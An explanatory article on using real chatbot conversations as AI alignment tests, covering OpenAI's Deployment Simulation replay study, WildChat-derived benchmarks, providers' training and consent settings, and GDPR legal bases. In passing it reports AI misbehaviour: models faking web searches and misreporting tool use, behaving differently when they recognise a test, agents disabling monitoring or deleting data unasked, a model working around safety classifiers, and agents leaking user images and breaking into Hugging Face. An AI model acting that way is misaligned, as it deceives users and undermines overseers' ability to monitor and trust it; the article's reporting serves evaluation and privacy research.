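# Consent and Provenance When User Conversations Become AI Alignment Benchmarks

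## How and why do user conversations become tests of AI models?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply to whatever a person types. Before a company releases a new model, its staff try to find out whether it will, for example, help with a crime, invent a source, or report work it never did. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems behave as their developers or users intend. Much of the measurement in this field relies on alignment benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that measure whether a model behaves as intended. Each item is a prompt or the opening of a conversation, with a way of grading the model's reply.

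Researchers write many test items by hand and have models write many more. They also take items from conversations people have had with a chatbot about homework, code, money or a quarrel at home. Unlike invented prompts, these conversations involve users who may not know about the test and may have been writing about somebody else. The permission researchers should seek from these users depends largely on how they process a conversation before using it in a test.

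### One conversation, from chat to score

Suppose a woman named Nadia tells a chatbot that her younger sister Leila has multiple sclerosis. Leila teaches at the primary school in their small town and has told nobody else in the family. Nadia asks how to talk to her about the illness, and the chatbot suggests a few ways to begin. The next day Nadia writes that Leila changed the subject, and asks whether to let it rest or tell their mother. The chatbot answers, and the conversation ends. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that this invented conversation will mostly follow.

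The process begins when a company stores the text of a conversation on its servers, along with the account it came from and the date. University groups can also collect conversations, either by offering a free chatbot to people who agree to have their chats published or through data donation, in which users export their own chat history and give it to researchers under a consent form. Academic projects may also need approval from an ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB).

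The company then filters the conversations it has. Under an opt-in rule, it uses a conversation only if the user has actively allowed this, while under an opt-out rule, it uses the conversation unless the user has refused. Williams and colleagues kept only ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, traffic from outside software that connects to OpenAI's models, and their own colleagues' chats. They also excluded every conversation with an attached file, because their software could not yet process attachments. If Nadia had uploaded Leila's hospital letter, this filter would have removed the chat.

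The next step is de-identification, in which software removes names, account links and similar details, though a person may still be recognisable. The software deletes "Nadia", "Leila" and the account number, but depending on how thorough it is, the text might still describe a younger sister with multiple sclerosis who teaches at a primary school in a small town and is keeping the diagnosis from her mother. A colleague at that school could well work out who she is, which would be re-identification. Anonymisation is a stricter standard because it requires changing the data so that nobody can reasonably identify anyone in them. Leila is also a third party, someone described in a conversation she did not take part in, and no setting in Nadia's account records what Leila would have wanted.

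Replay turns a real conversation into a test by removing the old model's reply and having a new model write one, which a grader then scores. The researchers pick one of the user's messages at random, keep everything up to and including it, and delete the rest. If they pick Nadia's second message, the new model receives her first question, the old model's suggestions and the news that Leila changed the subject, and writes its own answer. Nadia never sees this answer, so she can't react to it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful gain in accuracy, so they settled on a single reply.

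Another model grades the replies, using written instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. One category covers replies in which a model claims first-hand experience of the physical world. If the new model told Nadia that it, too, had once comforted a sister, the grader would flag the reply and add it to a count. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the rate predicted from replay was 15.4 such replies per 100,000, and the rate in real use after release was 34.5.

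Provenance is the record of where a conversation came from, what permission came with it and what people did to it. For Nadia's chat, a full record would include her account setting on the day of collection, the de-identification step, and each test that used the text. If she later asks for withdrawal, meaning that nobody should use or distribute the conversation any longer, somebody will need this record to find it.

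### Four uses, with different readers

Replay is one possible use of a conversation like this. The stakes for the two sisters depend mainly on who can read the conversation, which varies by use.

The developer may use all or part of the conversation as a training item, adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. Nadia's chat might help teach a later model to ask what Leila wants before suggesting that anyone tell their mother. The conversation then slightly influences what the model writes to everybody, although outsiders do not ordinarily see the original.

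A private test item, by contrast, does not change a model's weights, and it stays inside the company, which can run it on each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September of that year, describes one such collection, called Production Benchmarks ("production" is the industry's term for real use by customers). The company built it around difficult cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A separate set for users under 18 includes examples derived from production, some of them about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI's wording does not make clear how much of the users' original text the items preserve. Still, a search for the hardest cases in such categories will probably find many of the conversations that users would least want a stranger to read.

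Anyone can download published test items. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes one well-known example, WildBench, which researchers built from over a million logs of real users' chats. WildBench is a derived benchmark, meaning one built from conversations in an earlier dataset. That dataset is WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed on a consent screen to have their conversations published. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists WildGuard and WildHallucinations as two more benchmarks that researchers have made from WildChat.

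Finally, aggregate analysis studies many conversations but releases only counts and summaries. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and judge whether the chatbot had done something to cause it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Most of the results were general, such as the finding that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than its predecessor, GPT-4o. But Sheahan went beyond counts and summaries by including a table of individual cases, paraphrased, translated into English where necessary, and with direct quotations redacted. One user wanted help making a girl cry, and another wanted a message asking somebody for a gift card. A chat like Nadia's could appear in such a table, and Leila, or someone who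 knows her, might recognise it.

The same conversation can serve in more than one of these ways. When OpenAI replays a chat, the chat works as a private test item, and what the public gets to see is a rate. (Strictly, OpenAI draws a sample of recent traffic for this purpose and keeps no fixed set, so the sample is not quite a benchmark in the sense defined above. For the person who wrote the chat the difference is slight.)

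### Why developers want the real thing

People who write tests by hand can only test for failures they have thought of. They also tend to choose hard or extreme prompts, which are useful for seeing how a model behaves under stress but give little idea of how often it will fail in ordinary use. Models can often tell a test from normal use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves well mainly because it has recognised a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

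A sample of real conversations should help with all of this, because it looks like normal use and contains the situations people actually bring, in roughly the same proportions. On June 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* presented a method based on such samples, called Deployment Simulation. The company uses an unreleased model to generate new replies to recent conversations, runs graders on them to count misbehaviour, and treats the resulting rate as a forecast. After release, it checks the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

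The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 conversations date from a two-week period shortly after that model's release, and the study used them mainly to check whether the forecasts had come true. So a user's conversation could be included in the study without being used as the opening of a forecast.

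Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned misalignment and test awareness, such as lying about the use of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. For GPT-5.4 they preregistered their forecasts, filing them publicly in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. They filed the first version on March 6, before the model's release, then improved the simulation after release and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the forecasts were blind to the results, although OpenAI produced some of them after release.

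The researchers scored each forecast by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reported a median error of the same size, which is respectable for such rare events, across all its forecasts, including retrospective ones for earlier models.

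When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately challenging prompts, did so in 7 of 13. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did not beat, overall, the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but a few large errors cancelled that advantage. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is encouraging because developers mostly worry about changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

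The worst miss concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. The predicted rate from replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the live product, and much less to changes in what users were asking. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is also the best example of what real conversations can reveal. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no one had written a test for it. The team later found it by running an automated search over replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

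The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as normal use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. Many of the traditional evaluations were recognisable by their exam-style questions or by requests to produce a file named solution.py. Some of the real users whose chats it mislabelled were asking for help with schoolwork or trying out the model.

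Tests built from real chats are not necessarily realistic, however. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, with Arena-Hard, whose makers filtered its prompts from Chatbot Arena. They scored both on eight aspects of how a model handles a conversation with a user, such as clarifying a vague request. Chatbot Arena earned partial credit on four of the eight and Arena-Hard on one, although both used the same raw material. They conclude that how researchers construct a benchmark determines what it measures, whatever the source of the data. On this view, Deployment Simulation is strong partly because it samples uniformly, which a derived benchmark of selected hard prompts does not.

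### Why it takes so many conversations

Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary chats, which is why testers want so many of them. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A failure with a rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, has about a 3% chance of appearing in 1,000 replayed conversations, a 26% chance in 10,000, and a 95% chance in 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll give the 95% figure for their own sample.

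A single instance of misbehaviour is weak evidence, since graders make mistakes and one odd reply is easy to overlook. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed they would reliably detect a pattern only if it occurred at least ten times. Allowing also for up to ten new patterns at once, they needed the full 700,000 conversations to rule out failures that occur in about 0.003% of conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything less frequent than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a sample of a million conversations would usually contain no instance of a disaster that happens once in ten million, so developers still have to look for such failures through adversarial testing.

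The number of users also limits how researchers can get consent. They will not write to 1.3 million people about one experiment, so they have to rely on a setting or a consent screen that each person saw once, perhaps long ago. Consent also affects the sample, because one that leaves out everyone who refused is no longer a sample of all users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic they were able to use, and they name privacy changes among the things that could make future samples less like real use.

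### From chats to agents

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and calling other services. Such a session is harder to replay than an ordinary conversation because the new model may issue a command that the old one never did, and somebody has to supply the result. Running an untested model on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

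Williams and colleagues studied this problem using roughly 120,000 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions came from OpenAI employees, whose traffic the ChatGPT study had excluded. A second model stood in for the tools by generating plausible results. To do this well, it needed the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of tool results from other conversations, and read-only access to network services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This complicates provenance because a convincing replay of one person's session may draw on the files and records of many others who took no part in it.

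OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. These replays also cast some doubt on the reassuring figures from June. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. OpenAI points out that several models had produced the original traffic, which makes the two rates harder to compare, and that Astra was still flagged less often than Sol on tasks where neither model showed such signs. It also found that reasoning about graders and oversight was about as common in simulation as in production. Even so, a real opening message seems to add less realism when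 the tools are simulated. In the discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* on the forum LessWrong, one participant reported that models tend to remark on being tested after a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real and simulated sessions.

Replay is not unique to OpenAI. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (March 2026) proposes "mock replay", in which a company reruns its agents' past investigations with a new model, gives the model the recorded tool results, and compares the verdicts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that it ran an automated behavioural audit of its Mythos 5.1 model and monitored the model's internal use. The monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers. Such monitoring also depends on real sessions, but it finds problems after they occur, whereas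 replay is meant to find them beforehand.

### A public substitute, and what it cannot settle

The work described so far relies on conversations that only the developer can see. Sheahan and Carroll therefore tried the same method on WildChat, which any researcher can download. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The rates seemed unlikely to match because the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

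WildChat was a better substitute for recent private data than that description suggests. Across three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance. The WildChat conversations also elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly its real rate, although people wrote them before the model existed.

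WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger on the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting whether a task is complete, than in the other categories. That figure looks odd next to an overall average of 2.44. It comes from an analysis of five models instead of three, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of it. The grouping is also loose, since it includes fabricated facts, which any chat can produce. Still, larger errors on agentic misbehaviour are to be expected from a collection of short chats that rarely involve tools, and they matter more as people hand more work to agents.

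Researchers may not need real conversations to rank models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that could be compared, their ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses only synthetic scenarios. They are unsure why. WildChat may pick up a general tendency that extends to more serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common, ordinary faults. In either case, a researcher who only wants to know which of two models behaves better has less justification for using people's private chats than one who needs to know how often a model fails.

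Release decisions depend on rates, though, and the private data that give the better forecasts are closed to outside checking. Independent researchers can download WildChat and repeat the replay, but they cannot see the real rates against which OpenAI measured the result, so they must also trust the company's evidence that WildChat is a fair substitute. They generally lack the models' full written reasoning too. In the test by Williams and colleagues, average error on the misalignment categories was 2.5 with that reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

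OpenAI could not open its logs without exposing Nadia, Leila and everyone else in them. Sheahan and Carroll would rather other companies validated public datasets against their private traffic. They would also like newer public collections, with long sessions and tool use, for outsiders to work with. These collections would improve independent checks, but they would require many more people to let strangers read their conversations. The sessions would also contain more about the users, and the people around them, than the short chats in WildChat do.

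## What have chatbot users agreed to?

The chatbot company never asked Nadia whether it could use her questions about Leila in a test. It relies on the terms she accepted when she opened her account and on a switch in her settings that she may never have looked at. Anyone who wants to know what she agreed to has to read those terms together with the company's help pages and the label on the switch, which don't always match.

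### Training is the usual default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from May 2025. It examines 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect the documents new users see. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats. The researchers wrote "appear" because the documents often left out essential information. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six of them.

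Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, repeated the exercise in February 2026 for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared policies, help pages and the screens that users see, but did not audit the companies' internal practices. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default. The comparison did not cover Meta or Microsoft, so the most careful evidence on them is from 2025. However, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) still listed Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot in September 2026 among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

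OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026). Users can opt out in the app's data controls or through a separate privacy portal, and the opt-out applies to new conversations. They can also open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not train on. If they later save it, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's usual setting.

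The coding agent Codex has a separate control for training on "full environments", which changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect. This control may matter more to a programmer than the ChatGPT setting, because a copy of the user's code helps make a replayed agent session convincing.

Google's labels are harder to interpret. Christakis describes two controls. One covers recordings made in Gemini's voice mode, which Google does not use for improvement by default. The other, called "Keep Activity", is broader and covers the transcripts of the same conversations. A user who has left the recordings setting off could easily assume that the transcripts were excluded too. One of the five providers also lets users keep their chat history only if they allow wider reuse of their chats.

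Many users probably do not know any of this. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. Nadia's conversation is about health, and under the usual default a company may train on it.

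### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Privacy Policy* not to train on a user's chats unless its systems had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported the material to the company (for example, through a feedback button), or the user had explicitly opted in. Some later accounts wrongly describe this as a promise never to train on conversations at all.

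In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would start training on chats and coding sessions from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. Anthropic argued that the data would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its detection of harmful content more accurate. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to developers who use Claude through its API.

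New users would choose during sign-up, and existing users would see a pop-up window. Anthropic first planned for the terms to take effect on September 28 but moved the date to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After October 8, users had to make a selection to continue using Claude. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats.

The choice also determined how long Anthropic kept the data. It would keep chats for five years if the user agreed and for 30 days, as before, if the user refused. Christakis recommends that companies stop linking the two decisions. Users could still delete a conversation, which kept it out of future training. The five-year period also applied to feedback, which Anthropic had previously kept for ten years, according to its *Data input controls and audit*.

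Anthropic presented all this as giving users a choice, but critics called it an opt-out, mainly because of the pop-up. Anonyome's *Claude privacy* describes a large black "Accept" button and, below it in smaller text, a switch already set to "On". Anonyome sells privacy software and has an interest in an unflattering account, but a report from the news site TechCrunch, *Anthropic users face a new choice*, similarly describes users as agreeing to help the company "by not opting out".

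Anthropic's use of the term "opt-in" is only partly justified. Every existing Claude user had to get past a screen that raised the question of training, whereas OpenAI's switch sits in a settings menu that a user may never open. Anyone who ignored Anthropic's screen lost access to Claude, and their silence was not treated as permission for training. But an opt-in rule requires a positive step towards that particular use. A person who pressed "Accept" and left the switch alone took a positive step only to accept new terms, and permission for training came with it, so for that person the arrangement worked as an opt-out.

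Anthropic's policy on training data, as of December 2026, nevertheless describes such conversations as ones "where the user has opted into" their use. This is a problem for provenance, because a record marked "opted in" could refer to someone who read the notice and agreed, or to someone who just wanted to dismiss it. A useful record would include the screen the user saw and whether the switch was on or off when it appeared.

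The change also makes the baseline study harder to interpret. King and colleagues date their documents to May 2025, when Anthropic's old rule still applied, yet they count Anthropic among the developers that train by default. Their paper includes a figure from August 2025, so they may have taken the announcement into account. Either way, their description fits Anthropic's later terms better than its earlier ones.

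### Where the terms stand

The table gives the latest date with good evidence on each point. The third column combines five companies because the comparative studies report several findings for a whole group.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default for training** | On (August 2026) | The user must choose; the 2025 pop-up showed the switch already on | On for Meta and Microsoft (May 2025) and for Google, xAI and DeepSeek (February 2026) |
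| **Way to refuse** | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in data controls, or use the privacy portal | Turn off the model-training setting in Privacy Settings | Varies; some of the six developers in the study by King and colleagues offered no opt-out (May 2025) |
| **Retention** | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions (December 2026) | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days (February 2026) | Google may keep Gemini chats that a person has reviewed for up to three years after deletion (February 2026) |
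| **Business customers** | Excluded unless the organisation opts in (December 2026) | Outside the consumer training terms (July 2026) | Usually excluded unless the customer opts in (2025) |
| **Minors** | Closed to under-13s; under-18s need a parent's permission (May 2026) | Not directed at under-18s (earlier policy); the company may ask for proof of age (July 2026) | Four of the six developers studied, a group that included OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared to train on children's chats (May 2025) |

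OpenAI does not use content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces or its API to improve its models unless the organisation agrees to share it. It does use consumers' conversations, even those about a sister's illness, unless they opt out. Companies with lawyers to read the contract therefore get a more protective default than individuals do. A benchmark drawn from such data will also contain little of the work that people do through their employers' accounts, which affects what it can measure.

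Chats excluded from training may still be stored. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety work, on every platform that offers the models. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats that long.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. A parent who links accounts with a teenager may also control whether OpenAI trains on the teenager's conversations. Linking is voluntary, and either side can end it at any time. OpenAI's help page mentions no separate training default for teenagers whose accounts are not linked. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 draw partly on real use, so the parents' control ought to cover testing as well as training, but the help page mentions only improving the models.

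### Feedback and safety flags

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Suppose Nadia opted out before she first wrote about Leila. The chatbot suggests telling their mother, and Nadia presses thumbs-down because she thinks this is terrible advice. She meant to comment on one reply, but OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including the diagnosis.

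As of August 2026, Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists feedback as a separate ground for using a conversation. Christakis found at least two providers whose feedback buttons silently override an opt-out, and recommends that a click never do so. This exception is particularly relevant to tests because a thumbs-down often marks a conversation in which the model did badly, and people who build difficult test items look for such conversations.

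Anthropic can use conversations flagged for safety without any action by the user. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, also from August 2026, allows the company to analyse these conversations to improve how it detects breaches of its usage policy and enforces the policy, including by training models for its own safety team. It may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*, as of November 2025. Its earlier policy also allowed it to reconnect flagged material to the user's account, after removing the link, to act against the person responsible.

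The argument for this exception is strong. If people could exempt themselves by changing a setting, those seeking help with a crime would be the first to do it, and the company would have fewer examples of what it most needs to detect. But the classifiers also flag innocent conversations, and in 2025 Anthropic gave reducing these false alarms as a reason for wanting more data. The classifiers might flag a frightened person's question about a relative's overdose, and Anthropic would then keep the conversation for two years instead of 30 days.

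OpenAI's storage exceptions are less specific. It normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but may keep content longer for security, safety or legal reasons, and gives no maximum period. The 30-day rule also does not apply to chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI does this when users let it use their content to improve its models, so users who gave that permission may delete a chat too late to have it removed.

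### People who may read a conversation

All five providers that Christakis compared reserve the right to have people read users' conversations. Only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface, telling them not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The others disclosed it only in their policies and help pages, where users are unlikely to look while chatting.

As of December 2026, an OpenAI help page lists four reasons authorised staff and outside contractors may see user content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support or fix a fault in the product, to deal with legal matters, and to improve model performance. Opting out removes only the last reason. The company says it logs all such access, limits it to people who need it, and trains them in privacy beforehand. It also sends selected portions of content to contractors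 for safety work and for annotation, in which people label or rate text.

So the switch does affect who may read a chat, though users can't tell this from its label. A user who leaves it on has permitted OpenAI to show the conversation to a contractor to improve its models. Somebody in a small town may worry more about a contractor reading the chat than about software learning from it. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health and other sensitive subjects, with no training, no advertising, strict limits on storage and as little human review as possible. In February 2026 no consumer chatbot offered anything equivalent.

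### The September 2026 image leak

AI agents, as well as people, can now pass on a user's data from inside a company. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, Reuters) reported that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training. According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), the agents had sent material from the company's internal training and testing systems to outside websites.

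The "Improve the model for everyone" setting affected whose images could leak. The images all came from users who had not opted out of training, so by OpenAI's account, a user who had turned the setting off would not have had an image in that pool. OpenAI also excludes business data by default. None of the reports suggests that the setting malfunctioned or that OpenAI ignored anyone's refusal. The failure came later, when agents with access to permitted data put it on the open internet.

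Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, explains that before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs a filter that takes out names, contact details and account numbers. Those details do not include faces. The company said it could not link the leaked images back to accounts, which gives the users some protection but also means OpenAI cannot tell them what happened. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them, so nobody outside the company can judge how much harm the leak did.

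In OpenAI's favour, the links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure. The leak also took place before OpenAI added safeguards in response to a more serious incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Still, three people familiar with the company's practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that user data might keep some personal details after anonymisation and might leak while a model worked. Both risks apply equally to private test items. A user who agrees to the use of their text in a private test because it will stay inside the company is relying on the company to control its agents as well as its staff.

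OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." The users had permitted training, or at least not refused it, and nobody argued that this permission extended to publication. Within days of the disclosure, James's guide for the technology site Engadget and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) were advising people on how to opt out.

### Does a training setting cover evaluation?

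A company can test a model on a conversation without training on it. If a ChatGPT user has turned off "Improve the model for everyone", may OpenAI still replay their chat to test a model?

OpenAI's conduct suggests that the model-improvement setting may cover testing as well as training. Its Deployment Simulation study included only users who had allowed model improvement, a filter that OpenAI described in June 2026 as "in accordance with our privacy policy". The setting's label also supports this reading, because finding out before release that a new model gives deceptive answers about its tools is a way of improving it, in the ordinary sense of the word.

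The privacy policy in force at the time is less clear. OpenAI lists improving its services and conducting research among its purposes. It also says it may de-identify personal data and use the result for research, and it does not make this subject to any setting. It mentions the opt-out immediately afterwards, but in connection with training. Later in the policy, however, it tells users they can choose whether their content may be used to "improve and train" its models, which sounds broader. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* contained the same passage on de-identified data in August 2026. A new American version took effect on September 10, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, again links the opt-out to training and not to research.

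The policy therefore has two possible readings. If the switch covers every kind of improvement, Nadia's refusal keeps her chat out of replay. If it covers only training, OpenAI could remove the names from her chat and replay it as research. To its credit, the company followed the broader reading in June, but the policy does not clearly require it to do so again.

OpenAI has been more explicit with its business customers. It tells organisations that choose to share their API data, but not ordinary ChatGPT users, that the data will help measure the quality of models and "inform future evaluation and training".

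The ambiguity's importance to a user depends on why she refused training. If she fears that a later model will repeat her words to a stranger, a private test should not trouble her, because it doesn't change the model's weights. If she doesn't want anyone at the company reading what she wrote about her sister, a test may be as unwelcome as training. It could even be worse, because staff who check a grader's decisions will tend to read the conversations where something went wrong.

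Anthropic has a written policy on evaluation for users who have agreed to training. In its policy on training data, it describes using "fixed sets of questions" to check the quality and safety of its models, which is close to a definition of a benchmark. It also describes research whose findings it publishes, and says it may use the same training material at more than one of these stages. A conversation collected through the training setting, a feedback button or a safety flag could therefore end up in a test. Few Claude users are likely to learn this, because Anthropic renamed the document the "Non-User Privacy Policy" in September 2025.

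Anthropic's pages differ slightly on what applies to users who have opted out. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic lists when it will use chats and coding sessions "including to improve our models", which suggests that the conditions also apply to other uses. The parallel list in *How do you use personal data in model training* covers only improving the models. The narrowest page is *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, where Anthropic says that turning the setting off keeps new chats out of future model training, but it does not promise to keep them out of tests. Anthropic's earlier privacy policy listed research separately from training and allowed the company to do research on de-identified data.

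These differences affect how to interpret a research pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026. The company said that the pilot's Claude Code sessions came from users who had opted in, but it did not state this restriction for Claude.ai chats. The policies do not justify inferring from this omission that the pilot included people who had refused. If the conditions apply to every use of a chat, the restriction covered Claude.ai even though Anthropic did not repeat it. If they apply only to training, the company may have believed that it could use de-identified chats for research regardless of a user's setting. Anthropic could resolve this by stating which users' chats were eligible.

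Christakis recommends separate controls for analytics, safety and training, but does not propose one for evaluation. One would let Nadia allow a private test while refusing training, or the reverse. Companies that prefer a single switch could at least label it "train and test our models", so that a refusal clearly covers both.

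## When does the law require consent?

Data protection law often lets a company use personal information without consent if it meets other conditions. The law may therefore not require a company to keep Nadia's chat out of its tests just because she turned off a switch, and if she left the switch on, the company may need to do more than rely on that. In the European Union, the conditions come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects information about any identifiable person. The GDPR also applies to American companies that offer a service to people in the EU.

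Suppose Nadia lives in Ireland. The company stored her conversation to answer her. Six months later, its safety team picks the chat as a private test item to check whether a new model respects Leila's wish to keep her illness secret. The team has removed the names, but people in the town could still recognise Leila, so the GDPR applies.

### Consent and contract

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. It lists six, three of which cover legal duties, emergencies and official tasks. That leaves consent, contract and legitimate interests, none of which ranks above the others.

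Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Nadia's agreement to training would not cover tests unless the company had mentioned tests when it asked. In a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. A training switch that is on by default would presumably fail for the same reason, so a company that uses one in Europe would need another legal basis for users who leave it on.

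Contract covers what a company must do to deliver the service a person signed up for. It allows the company to run Nadia's message through the model and to keep the conversation so that she can return to it later. It does not cover testing or training, because the company can answer Nadia without using her chat to assess or build another model. Adding a term in which users agree to help with testing would not change this, since the Court of Justice looks at whether the service could be provided without the testing.

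### Legitimate interests

Companies therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests, which lets them use data for their own purposes without consent if they pass a three-part test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explained how the test applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides regulators and does not decide any particular case. It mostly concerns training, but it defines a model's development as every stage before deployment, which would include testing before release. Much of the debate has been about text gathered from the web, and Christakis observes that scholars and regulators have largely neglected everyday chats.

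The company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot and improving threat detection as examples. Testing before release whether a model discloses information shared in confidence would surely qualify, but keeping a million chats in case they become useful for some future test would not.

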